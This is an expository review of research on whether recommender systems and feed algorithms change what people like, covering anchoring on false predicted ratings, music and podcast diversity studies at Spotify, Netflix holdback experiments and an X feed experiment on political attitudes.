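The people re-rating films were relying on memory. Someone who can't remember whether a film deserved three stars or four may take the number on the screen as a hint, without coming to like the film any more.

### Watching with a false prediction

In three experiments, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues reduced the role of memory by having people rate things they had just watched or read (*Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, 2013). They had already described the experiments in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011).

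In the first, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of a little-known sitcom episode. The researchers told most of them that a recommender expected them to give it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. Both numbers were invented. The average ratings were:

| When participants saw the prediction | Prediction of 1.5 | Prediction of 4.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.70 |
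| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.55 |
| Before watching, with a warning that the system was at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 | 0.25 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 stars on average. The gap of 0.70 stars is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions.

The second experiment used a real recommender and 197 new participants. Each participant watched a show they hadn't seen before. Beforehand, the researchers raised the system's predicted rating by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5, left it unchanged or hid it. Relative to the true predictions, ratings in the raised group were 0.52 stars higher than in the lowered group.

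In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the researchers altered the predicted ratings they saw by between half a star and one and a half stars. For each star of alteration, people's own ratings moved by 0.35 stars on average. The effect varied widely between people. The correlation between the alteration and a person's ratings ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few participants moved slightly away from the displayed number.

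*Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022), a review of this research, puts the general size of the effect at 0.35 stars. The television experiments suggest a smaller effect. Dividing their gaps by the three stars between the high and low predictions gives 0.23 stars per star for the sitcom and 0.17 for the real recommender. The review lists the same kind of effect for films, television, songs and jokes, but apart from the work of Cosley and colleagues, most of this evidence comes from the reviewers' own group.

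Showing accurate predictions had little effect on people's ratings. In the second experiment, people who saw the system's true prediction rated their show 0.13 stars above it on average, compared with 0.14 for people who saw no prediction. The spread of the differences was also about the same (standard deviations of 0.96 and 0.94), so seeing the prediction did not make people's ratings easier to predict. For jokes, the spread was slightly smaller when people saw an accurate prediction (0.97 against 1.07).

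### Does the error build up?

The researchers ask how far a system could sway people by repeating biased predictions. Suppose a viewer would give every season of a series 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that her rating moves 0.35 stars for each star of error in the prediction she sees. The system wrongly predicts 5 stars for the first season, so she gives it 3.7. If the system uses each rating as its next prediction, she gives the second season 3.2 and the third 3.1. The error shrinks each time because her rating moves by less than the error in the prediction. This agrees with Innovations Report, which concludes from the MovieLens experiments that recommenders correct themselves but take longer to do so than people had expected.

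A platform that deliberately added a star to her last rating every time would keep her ratings high, but they would settle at about 3.5. They could keep rising only if she also came to like the series more, and this example assumes that she doesn't.

### A different number or a different experience?

A false prediction could raise a rating through anchoring, in which people's estimates stay close to a number they have just seen. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the number a wheel of fortune landed on influenced people's guesses about the number of African countries in the United Nations. A viewer might likewise start from the displayed 4.5 stars and adjust too little, although she enjoyed the episode no more than anyone else.

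The prediction might also change the experience. Someone who expects a funny episode may laugh more. Or she may treat the prediction as information about the show's quality or her own taste, and give it some weight when she is unsure what she thinks. In an article that Low (2018) reposted, the researchers describe this as moving from "Do I like this?" to "Should I like this?"

Showing a false prediction after the episode is the best test of whether it can change a rating without changing the experience of watching. It can, because the gap was still 0.55 stars even though viewers had already laughed or been bored. A false prediction may also change the experience. The gap was 0.15 stars larger when people saw the prediction first, but the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 0.33 for that difference, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect on enjoyment.

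If only the number mattered, warning people that the system was at an early stage should not have changed the effect of its predictions. With the warning, the gap fell by 0.45 stars to 0.25 and was no longer statistically significant, and Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect is not purely numerical. But the fall has a standard error of about 0.35 stars, so the evidence that trust matters is only suggestive, and chance could also explain the result.

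In later work, Adomavicius and colleagues reported that lists of recommended items biased people's ratings when the lists included predicted ratings, but had no discernible effect without them. Most social media and video feeds don't show users how much the system expects them to like each item, so this bias would not apply to them. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues compared seven ways of displaying predicted ratings. Graphics produced less bias than numbers, but none of the designs removed it.

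In all three laboratory experiments, participants gave their ratings within the session. The researchers did not check later whether those who had seen a high prediction were more likely to choose another episode of the same show. The review describes the persistence of the effect as little studied and suggests testing it after delays of a day to a month. Without such a test, a higher rating is weak evidence that a viewer's preferences changed, because she might choose as she did before the next time she sees the show on a menu.

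### Paying more for a song

Participants may not have thought hard about their ratings, since they lost nothing by giving an extra star. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers' Willingness to Pay* (2018) put more at stake by asking people to name prices for digital songs. Its three experiments had 169 student participants in total. In the first, the researchers gave songs random star ratings and presented the ratings as personal predictions. In the second, they altered the predictions of a real system.

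Higher ratings raised the prices people offered. Carlson School of Management's *How Virtual Recommendations Shape Your Music Preferences* (2015) put the increase at 10–15% per star, while the later review gives almost 20%. At the higher figure, someone who would offer 50 cents for a song rated three stars would offer about 60 cents if it were rated four. The effect remained when participants had to listen to a sample before naming a price.

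These results make careless reporting a less likely explanation, since people were offering their own money. They also show that the effect doesn't require the displayed number and the response to be on the same scale. But a buyer is paying for future listening, and she can't know from a sample whether she will still enjoy the song after twenty plays. She may reasonably take a high prediction as evidence that she will, and offer more without liking what she has heard any better.

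Ratings can change what people choose when liking plays no part. In *Beyond the Stars*, Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2026) ran an online experiment that measured how much participants earned from the products they chose. When all consumers ranked the products alike, ratings helped them find better ones and raised their earnings. When different types of consumer valued different products, average ratings left average earnings unchanged but shifted money towards whichever type the early ratings favoured.

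### Showing a film and changing beliefs about it

A longer experiment on MovieLens tried to separate two ways a recommendation can lead someone to watch a film. It may bring the film to her attention or persuade her that she would enjoy it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues' plan for the experiment, *The Value of Recommender Systems* (2021), set a target of 1,100 participants who would each answer about 20 surveys.

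For each participant they took 750 films with high predicted ratings and sorted them into groups of three with similar predictions. They then randomly put one film from each group on each of three lists:

- They neither recommended the "held back" films nor asked about them.
- They asked about the "survey" films but never recommended them.
- They asked about the "recommended" films and also used them to fill the eight "top picks" on the participant's home page.

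The surveys appeared when a participant logged in, at most once a day. She reported any films she had watched since her last visit, then saw ten film posters. For each film she hadn't watched, she guessed what rating she would give it and said how sure she was. The survey did not show the site's predicted rating, but she could see it on the home page by moving the cursor over a title.

If people watch more of the survey films than of the held-back ones, being shown a film is enough to increase viewing. If they watch even more of the recommended films, recommendation increases viewing further. That further increase may come partly from the information in the recommendation and partly from position, since a film at the top of the home page draws more attention than a poster in a survey. The researchers therefore planned to compare each person's guesses before and after a recommendation. They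 expected the guesses to move towards the site's prediction and people to become surer of them.

*The Economics of Recommender Systems*, the paper on the completed experiment, uses this randomization and the survey answers to separate the effect of exposure from the effect of information. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) reports that the recommendations had a causal effect on users. Both exposure and information can affect users without changing their tastes.

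Participants also rated the films they watched, but comparing ratings across the lists would not show whether recommending a film made people like it more. The lists were equally appealing on average at the start, but participants chose which films to watch. A recommendation may persuade someone to watch a film she would otherwise have skipped, and such films may get lower ratings even if recommendations don't affect how much people like them.

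### Beliefs that spread to similar items

Aridor and colleagues also expected a person's belief about one film to affect her beliefs about similar ones. Someone who enjoys a Korean thriller becomes surer that she would enjoy others. If she dislikes risk, she may pick another thriller over a comedy she might like just as much but knows less about. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* describes simulations from 2020 in which users' beliefs could account for the narrowing that Nguyen and co-authors found on MovieLens. This is another way the narrowing could have occurred without a change in taste.

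People can also draw the wrong conclusions from a narrow sample. SciTechDaily reports that Giwon Bahg, Vladimir Sloutsky and Brandon Turner tested this in 2025 with 346 participants, who learned to sort imaginary, crystal-like aliens into types. Because the aliens were imaginary, nobody could know anything about them beforehand. Each alien had six features hidden behind grey boxes. In one condition, participants had to uncover every feature. In another, they could choose which features to uncover, while a personalization algorithm selected the aliens they were most likely to explore.

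The participants with the algorithm looked at fewer features and kept returning to the same ones. They often misclassified new aliens, and were more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Comparing these two conditions alone doesn't isolate the algorithm's effect, because only the participants with the algorithm could skip features.

The experiment measured what people believed, not how much they liked the aliens. A similar mistake could still affect what people choose to watch. In the researchers' example, someone new to a country's cinema happens to start with an action thriller, and a streaming service then recommends more of them. She may conclude that the country makes little else. If she stops looking for its comedies, she will seem, from her viewing history, to dislike them, but accurate information might be enough to change her choices.

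### Liking through repetition

A feed can also show someone the same song, or the same kind of song, dozens of times. In psychology, the "mere exposure effect" is the tendency to like something more after repeated contact with it, even without learning anything useful about it. This effect resembles the growing interest that Jiang and colleagues assume in their model more closely than anchoring does, and it doesn't require the platform to display a rating. The television and joke experiments can't measure it because participants rated each item after watching or reading it only once.

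The three-list design of the MovieLens experiment could be adapted to test this with music. A streaming service could sort songs a listener doesn't know into groups of three with similar predicted appeal. In each group, it would randomly pick one song to hold back, one to play once and one to play twenty times over a month. It would then play her all the songs, so that she had heard each one recently, and let her choose which to keep. It would promise that her choices would not affect later recommendations. If she kept more of the often-played songs, repetition would probably have changed her taste.

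The service would need to vary the number of plays more widely to find out how liking changes with further repetition. Listeners might like a song more over its first ten plays and less over the next fifty, as Knight's model implies, or they might keep liking it more, as they can in the model by Jiang and colleagues.

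## Have recommendations made taste in music and video more uniform?

Recommendations could make taste more uniform by narrowing what each person enjoys, or by leading different people to enjoy the same things. Researchers have looked for both effects mostly in records of what people play. They have compared recommenders with alternatives such as a popularity chart, an older algorithm or the listener's own searches, and their findings depend heavily on which alternative they chose.

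### Why a recommender might favour hits

Recommenders learn from records of past plays, so they tend to over-recommend popular items because they have too little data on the rest. This tendency is called "popularity bias." In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Daniel Fleder and Kartik Hosanagar theorized that a recommender that relies on past sales can't recommend a product that has hardly sold, even if people would like it, so successful products become more successful. Such a recommender can introduce each person to new products and still concentrate sales on fewer products, because it recommends the same new ones to similar people.

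*The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, illustrates this with four users who each consume a different item (A, B, C or D). A recommender then gets all four to consume A and B. Each person's consumption becomes more varied, and the individual concentration index (the chance that two of a person's plays are of the same item) falls from 1 to 0.5. But the index for the whole group rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and the chance that two different people's plays match rises from 0 to 0.5.

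How strong the bias is depends on how much a system can learn from each play. Suppose a system starts by assuming that a viewer has a 20% chance of finishing any title, and gives this assumption the weight of 50 viewings. Its estimate for a title is then

$$\frac{10+\text{finished viewings}}{50+\text{all viewings}}$$

where it counts only viewings by people similar to her. The last column of the table shows the estimates if engineers find a way to learn four times as much from each viewing.

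| Title | Viewings by similar people | Share who finished | Estimate | Estimate with better learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Moderately popular | 20 | 80% | 37% | 57% |
| Obscure | 5 | 80% | 25% | 37% |

People like her finish the two less popular titles far more often than the hit, but the system recommends the hit at first. As the system learns better, it ranks the moderately popular title above the hit but still ranks the obscure one below it. Popularity bias may therefore weaken as recommenders improve, and moderately popular titles should benefit first.

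### A popularity chart for unknown songs

A chart of the most popular items is one of the simplest recommenders. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how popularity information affects a music market. They built a website, Music Lab, with 48 songs by unknown bands, and recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers. Participants could listen to a song, rate it and then download it.

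Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", and each person saw only the download counts from their world. In the first experiment, everyone saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, the songs appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top for people who could see the counts.

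The researchers measured inequality between songs with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song gets the same share of downloads and close to 1 if a single song gets them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who saw no counts. Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, a reanalysis of the data, give these figures:

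| Experiment | Gini, counts hidden | Gini, counts visible (average of eight worlds) |
|---|---|---|
| Grid in random order | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Column, most downloaded first if counts were visible | 0.20 | 0.51 |

With 48 songs, a Gini coefficient of 0.20 means that the shares of two songs differ by 0.8 percentage points on average. At 0.51, they differ by 2.1 points, which is as much as the average song's share.

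Different songs became the most popular in different worlds. The songs that did best among people who saw no download counts rarely did badly in these worlds, and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In the second experiment, a song's share of downloads differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points between worlds. When the researchers randomly split the people who saw no counts into two halves, the average difference between the halves was only 0.4 points.

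Random groups of similar people, given the same songs, agreed on different favourites. Someone who saw only one group would have concluded that its members shared a taste. Salganik and colleagues point out that people who know more about each other's choices *seem* to agree more in their musical preferences. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment, with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers inverted the popularity ranking. Over time, the false popularity became real for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

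Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising, critics and far more songs. But everyone in a Music Lab world saw the same download counts, whereas a personalized recommender can recommend different songs to different people.

### From a chart to personal predictions

Holtz and colleagues studied what happens when a platform replaces a popularity chart with personal predictions. From 18 April to 2 May 2019, Spotify ran a test on 852,937 paying subscribers in seventeen countries who had never played a podcast on the app. They all saw a shelf called "Podcasts to Try" near the top of the home screen. For about half, it held the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age group and country. For the others, a neural network chose ten podcasts, using mainly the music they had listened to.

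Personalized recommendations increased podcast plays per user by 29%. The whole increase came from people who otherwise wouldn't have tried podcasts. About 6.5% of users who got these recommendations played a podcast, compared with 4.8% in the other group. People who would have listened anyway played slightly fewer.

Two people in the personalized group were less likely to resemble each other. The researchers' measure of how far listeners' mixes of categories depart from the average mix rose by 6%. Listening also spread over more shows, and the Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most popular podcasts fell from 0.692 to 0.642. Meanwhile, each listener's own mix seemed to narrow. Holtz and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy,

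$$H=-\sum_c s_c\ln s_c$$

where $s_c$ is the share of a person's plays in category $c$. It is 0 if all her plays fall in one category and 0.69 if they fall equally in two. Among people who played at least one podcast, average entropy was 11.5% lower in the personalized group.

This narrowing is less certain than the percentage suggests, because a podcast can have several category tags and the researchers divided each play evenly among them. Someone who played only one episode therefore had an entropy of 0.69 if the show was tagged "Comedy" and "Stories", but 0 if it was tagged only "True Crime". Listeners in the test averaged only about 1.5 plays, so the tags could make a large difference. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy comes from shows with fewer tags. Fewer tags could also make listeners look more different from each other. The Gini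 coefficient for shows is better evidence that personalization spread listeners more evenly across shows, because it doesn't use tags.

### Two months of updates at Netflix

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on film and television, a holdback experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days from February to April 2025. One group kept the recommender, which was already sophisticated, as it was at the start. The other received every update released during the period, including new model designs and changes in how much weight training gives to plays, viewing time and "thumbs" ratings. All the authors worked at Netflix (Guy Aridor also worked on the MovieLens experiment with three lists of films). Since both groups had personalized recommendations throughout, the experiment compares newer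 algorithms with older ones and can't show what would happen with no algorithm.

The updates reduced concentration by 5.7% in recommendations and by 1.2% in plays. Aridor and colleagues divided the titles into "superstars" (the most-played 5%), the "middle tail" (the next 45%) and the "long tail" (the bottom half). Both recommendations and viewing moved from the superstars to the middle tail, with almost no change for the long tail.

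Their explanation is a model of popularity bias with three titles: a hit, a moderately popular title and an obscure one. The system tries to identify the title that suits the viewer best, and recommends the hit if it fails. If a share $p_M$ of viewers would like the moderately popular title best, and the system identifies these viewers with probability $q_M$, that title gets a share $p_M q_M$ of all recommendations. The hit gets

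$$p_S+p_M(1-q_M)+p_L(1-q_L)$$

where $S$ stands for the hit and $L$ for the obscure title. Suppose the three titles are the best choice for 50%, 40% and 10% of viewers, and an update raises $q_M$ from 0.6 to 0.7 and $q_L$ from 0.2 to 0.25. The hit's share of recommendations falls from 74% to 69.5%, and the moderately popular title's share rises from 24% to 28%. The obscure title gains only half a percentage point, partly because so few viewers like it best. No viewer's taste has changed.

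With millions of viewers, the concentration of plays almost equals the chance that plays by two different people are of the same title. The updates therefore made viewers slightly less alike in what they watched. The number of different titles each viewer played also rose by 1.2%, twice the percentage increase in total plays, so individual viewing didn't narrow by this measure. But Aridor and colleagues counted titles, not genres, so viewers may have watched more titles of the same kind.

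View hours rose by only 0.37%, but the updates covered just two months of work on a system in development for two decades, and the weekly gains held steady or grew during the test. Viewers also began a slightly larger share of their sessions from recommendations.

### Going back to an older recommender

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* looks at a larger change. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, built a statistical model of what two million American Netflix users choose from about 7,000 titles. They used it to estimate what would happen if Netflix replaced its recommender:

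| Replacement | Change in engagement | Variety of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization, Netflix's method about ten years earlier | −4% | Much lower |
| Recommendations based on popularity | −12% | Much lower |
| Random recommendations | −16% | Hardly higher |

According to these estimates, consumption is more varied under the modern system than under its predecessor, and almost as varied as it would be with random recommendations. But the percentages are predictions from a model, and nobody switched real subscribers to these alternatives.

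To check the model, Netflix ran an experiment that randomly raised or lowered the share of recommendations from different categories. People who see fewer comedies, for example, may watch dramas instead or stop watching for the evening. Economists call the rate at which people move from one option to another a "diversion ratio". The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with those in the experiment. This is good evidence that the model captures what people watch when a category becomes less visible. It is weaker support for the figures in the table, since removing all personalization is a much bigger change than showing fewer comedies. Every author except Aridor, a paid contractor, was a Netflix employee with a financial stake in the company.

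Zielnicki and colleagues also asked why people who are recommended a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who is not. They attribute 51.3% of the gap to selection, meaning that the system picks people who were already more likely to watch. Another 41.9% comes from targeting, because a recommendation has a larger effect on these people than on others. The remaining 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on anybody. Crediting the recommender with the whole gap would therefore overstate its influence on viewing by about a factor of two, and whether it changed anyone's taste is a separate question.

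### Listening that people choose themselves

Neither the podcast test nor the Netflix holdback had a comparison group without recommendations. Anderson, Maystre and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify*, approximated that comparison by dividing each person's listening into two kinds. "Organic" listening comes from the user's own searches, library and playlists. In "programmed" listening, such as radio stations and personalized playlists, the service picks the songs. The records, from July 2019, covered over 100 million people and about 70 billion plays, but most of the analysis included only paying subscribers.

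The researchers first placed songs in a mathematical space in which songs that often appear on the same playlists lie close together. Each song is an arrow in this space, and a listener's centre is the average of the arrows for everything she played. Her score is the average cosine of the angle between her songs and this centre:

$$\text{GS}=\frac{\sum_j w_j\cos(s_j,\mu)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the number of times she played song $s_j$ and $\mu$ is her centre. A high score means narrow listening. Someone who divides her time equally between two songs at right angles scores 0.71, and someone whose two songs are only 20 degrees apart scores 0.98. A measure that only counted plays would treat these two listeners as equally varied.

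For the vast majority of users, programmed listening was less varied than organic listening. People whose listening had become more varied since July 2018 tended to have shifted from programmed listening towards their own playlists.

Anderson and colleagues say they can't tell whether the algorithms cause the narrowing. Suppose a woman listens to a radio station based on one jazz song while she works, and in the evening searches for whatever comes to mind. Her programmed listening will be narrower than her organic listening even if the station never influences what she searches for. Similarly, curiosity about new genres may lead someone to start building her own playlists.

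Programmed listening in this study also includes charts and playlists compiled by human editors. *Follow the Guides* (2021), a study of the French streaming service Deezer, suggests that editorial and algorithmic recommendations may play opposite roles, so an average over both could hide what each one does. The Deezer researchers also found that the relation between recommendations and variety depends on the type of user, and they prefer the term "filter niches" to "filter bubbles".

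Streaming seems to have broadened listening at first. Anderson and colleagues cite work by Datta and co-authors, who followed listeners across many platforms and found that people played more music, and a wider variety of it, after they took up streaming. Recommendations can't explain all of this change, because a subscription also lets people try any song at no extra cost. But the finding is evidence against the idea that streaming services as a whole narrowed people's listening.

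Variety also matters to the platforms. Among Spotify's least active subscribers, those with the narrowest listening were 25 percentage points more likely to leave within a year than those with the most varied. If narrow listening causes people to leave, a platform optimizing its recommendations for the long term would have a reason not to encourage it. But the cause may instead be commitment to music, which could lead people both to listen widely and to keep their subscriptions. In a randomized test, choosing songs to match the user's taste made more difference for narrow listeners than for varied ones. A narrow listener could therefore be easier to please now but more likely to cancel within a year.

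### Why the findings disagree

Research on the variety of what people consume has taken a "comparative turn", according to Shakespeare, Chareyron and Roth (2025) in *Reframing the filter bubble through diverse scale effects in online music consumption*. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from what researchers chose to compare. For example, Holtz and colleagues describe a field experiment by Dokyun Lee and Hosanagar, published in 2019, in which introducing a recommender left individual consumers' purchases at least as varied as before but made sales more concentrated overall. This is almost the reverse of the podcast result.

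| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Each person | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salganik and colleagues | Visible download counts with none | Not reported | More concentrated |
| Lee and Hosanagar | A recommender with none | As varied or more so | More concentrated |
| Holtz and colleagues | Personal predictions with a demographic chart | Less varied by category | Less concentrated |
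| Aridor and colleagues | Newer algorithms with older ones | Slightly more titles | Less concentrated |

Holtz and colleagues suggest that their results may differ from Lee and Hosanagar's partly because they counted categories, while earlier researchers mostly counted products. This could explain the results for individuals. If a listener goes from three shows in three categories to five true-crime shows, their listening becomes more varied by number of shows but less varied by number of categories. But it can't explain the results for everyone combined, because the researchers in the podcast test also found less concentration when they counted shows.

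The choice of comparison explains those results better. Lee and Hosanagar added recommendations where there had been none, whereas Spotify replaced a list of hits with them. The same recommender, with a moderate popularity bias, could concentrate consumption in the first case and spread it out in the second.

The effect of recommendations on diversity also depends on how mature the algorithm is. Aridor and colleagues argue that better systems need less data to recommend a title with confidence, so they rely less on hits. But they think this depends on the system's stage of development, and that moderately popular titles gain most only if the system already serves fans of the hits well and has some data on those titles. Even early systems can increase diversity, though. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and co-authors, who found that YouTube's recommendations were already increasing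 the diversity of video views in 2010.

It is unclear how far the Netflix results apply to short video. An app like TikTok gets a reaction every few seconds, so it could learn unusual interests much faster than Netflix can. But it also has to constantly rank clips that nobody has watched yet, and a clip that does well with its first viewers could benefit from the same kind of feedback as a song in Music Lab. In the sleep-reminder experiment on a Chinese short-video platform, a few celebrity clips changed the average mix of categories in people's feeds for weeks, but that average doesn't measure whether users' feeds became more alike.

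### Did anyone's taste change?

The experiments establish that different rankings lead people to play different things in music, podcasts and television. There is much less evidence that rankings change people's preferences, but two of the experiments provide some.

Participants in Music Lab decided first whether to listen to a song and then whether to download it, and Krumme and colleagues modelled the two decisions separately. In their simulation, a song's chance of getting a listen depends on the appeal of its title, its position on the screen and its downloads so far. The chance that a listener then downloads it is fixed at the rate among people who saw no download counts. In the second experiment, the Gini coefficient was 0.52 in the simulated market and 0.51 in the real one. In the first, it was 0.40 in the simulated market and 0.35 in the real one. Krumme and colleagues conclude that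 visible popularity affected which songs people tried but not how they judged a song after hearing it.

If that is right, a popularity chart can make consumption very uniform without changing taste. But Krumme and colleagues adjusted the strength of social influence to fit each experiment, and a model in which popularity also made people like a song a little more might fit just as well. They also found no relation between the appeal of a song's title and how often people downloaded the song after listening to it. That result comes from participants who saw no download counts, so it can't show that the counts had no influence on judgement. A more direct test would compare each song's download rate among listeners who saw the counts with its rate among those who didn't. In laboratory experiments by Adomavicius and colleagues, false predictions changed people's ratings of a programme they had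 just watched, so it would be surprising if download counts never had a similar effect.

The Netflix data are harder to interpret. With better recommendations, viewers finished 1.3% more titles and gave 0.57% more positive ratings over the 60 days, but the share of titles they rated positively fell slightly. One might expect that share to rise if the recommendations had strengthened people's tastes. Aridor and colleagues suspect that the new recommendations led people to try extra titles that they liked less than their usual choices. Those titles could hide a small increase in liking for the rest.

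Zielnicki and colleagues' statistical model allows preferences to change, because it updates its estimate of a viewer's taste with each title she watches. But the update after she watches a thriller could reflect either a new liking for thrillers or one she already had. The researchers say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in distinguishing between the two, so the model's success at predicting choices is not evidence that viewing changed anyone's taste.

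The podcast test comes closest to measuring a lasting change. During the test, people given personalized recommendations also played 10% more podcasts from parts of the app that the experiment didn't alter, such as search and the user's library. Holtz and colleagues see this as a sign that personalized recommendations could affect preferences. A simpler explanation is that people who discover a show on the home screen can follow it and play the next episode from their library.

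When the test ended, Spotify removed the shelf for both groups, and the differences between them quickly shrank or, in some cases, disappeared. This was true across the app for the number of plays, the variety of each person's listening and the differences between listeners. In late May, Spotify gave everyone the personalized version, which would have made the groups more alike regardless of any change in their tastes. The first weeks after the test are therefore the most informative, because neither group had the shelf then.

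A strong new taste should have lasted after the shelf disappeared, but people had little chance to form one during the test. The shelf was removed from a user's home screen as soon as she played or followed any podcast, and most listeners had played only one or two episodes by the end. Holtz and colleagues note that long exposure may have different effects, and two weeks of podcast suggestions are weak evidence about the effects of years of personalized playlists.

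## Do feed-ranking algorithms change political attitudes?

Political surveys avoid one problem with plays and clicks, which depend on the options a recommender shows. People with very different feeds can answer the same question about immigration or the war in Ukraine, so a difference between their answers can't come from being offered different options. In the best-known experiments that used such surveys, run during the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranking to a chronological feed and detected no effect on their political attitudes.

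Those users had already been using the algorithm, some of them for years. If it had changed their views early on and the change had lasted, turning it off would have no visible effect. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, therefore tested the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

### Seven weeks on X

In 2023, users of X (formerly Twitter) could choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from the accounts they followed, newest first. "For you", the default, used an algorithm that reordered those posts, hid some of them and added posts from other accounts. That July, the researchers began an experiment in which X played no part. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov and asked which feed they used. They then randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on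 it until a second survey about seven weeks later. In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys.

Of these participants, 24% had been using the chronological feed and 76% the algorithmic one. The study therefore contains two experiments, one on switching the algorithm on and one on switching it off. In the second survey, participants ranked policy issues by priority and gave their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Gauthier and colleagues combined the answers into one index.

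Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.12 standard deviations more conservative than those who stayed (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the index followed a bell curve, this shift would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, calls the effects small by the usual conventions but points out that they appeared after only seven weeks (quoted in Dolan, 2026, *X’s feed algorithm shifts users’ political opinions to the right*).

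Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, switching it off had no such effect. Their index moved by 0.02 standard deviations, which is well within the range of chance. Individual questions follow the same pattern:

| | Chronological throughout | Switched algorithm on | Algorithmic throughout | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
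| Had no positive view of President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Neither switch changed which party people identified with, or their "affective polarization", meaning how much more warmly they felt towards their own party than the other. The estimates make a change of more than about 0.04 standard deviations unlikely. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that such loyalties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The shift in opinions seemed to come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats hardly moved, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

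### Why switching on and switching off might differ

Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds, chronological and algorithmic. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the algorithmic ones, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. The algorithm cut the share of posts from news organizations from 26.7% to 11.3% and raised the share from political activists from 21.5% to 27.3%.

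Gauthier and colleagues think the effect of switching the algorithm on can persist after people switch it off, because it changes whom they follow. They checked the accounts followed by 2,387 participants who had shared their usernames. Those who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists than those who had stayed on the chronological feed (by 0.18 standard deviations). As a result, the chronological feeds they would see if they switched back contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

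Suppose a woman on the chronological feed follows 20 accounts, none run by activists. She turns the algorithm on, it shows her posts by activists she had never heard of, and she follows five of them. When she turns it off again, activists run a fifth of the accounts in her feed. An experiment that studied only the second switch would compare her with someone who had also followed such activists but kept the algorithm on. It could easily find no difference between them, although both had changed.

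The asymmetry is unlikely to be a statistical accident, although one effect can be significant and another not even when the two are about the same size. If switching off reversed the effect of switching on, it would have moved the index by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, from a group three times as large. Based on the published figures, the gap between these two values is roughly 2.9 standard errors.

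People chose their own starting feeds, so random assignment makes the comparison fair within each starting group but not between the groups. Those who started on the chronological feed were older and more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more of them used X for hard news (73%, compared with 68%). The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to match the other on such characteristics, but they can't rule out differences they didn't measure. For example, people who left the default feed may want more control over what they read, and may also react differently to the same posts.

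The experiment also had no group that turned the algorithm on and then off again. The conclusion that its effects persist comes from combining results from two different groups. Newcomers' opinions changed when they started using the algorithm, and established users' opinions didn't change when they stopped. In the table, the newcomers end up close to the established users after seven weeks, as one would expect if the algorithm works quickly and its effect lasts. But the two groups might also have differed for other reasons. A direct test would switch people from the chronological feed to the algorithm for seven weeks, return half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone some months later.

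Gauthier and colleagues find some support for their explanation in experiments that paid people to leave a platform. Leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization, perhaps because it cut people off from the accounts they followed as well as from the algorithm. But quitting Facebook also frees up time and changes where people get their news, so those experiments can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

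### A new preference or a new menu?

The algorithm had shown users a wider range of accounts they could choose to follow. People who stayed on the chronological feed mostly never saw the activists whom the others began to follow. Some of them might have followed those activists straight away if they had seen them. This is the same situation as in zdgroff's example of someone discovering a YouTube channel.

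Continuing to follow an account is even weaker evidence of a new taste. A follow lasts until the user cancels it, so an account she has lost interest in may stay on her list for years. The proposed mechanism therefore works even if nobody's preferences change, because the accounts a user chose to follow continue to affect which posts she is offered. To test whether tastes also changed, researchers could show both groups the same unfamiliar accounts, with sample posts, and ask which they would follow.

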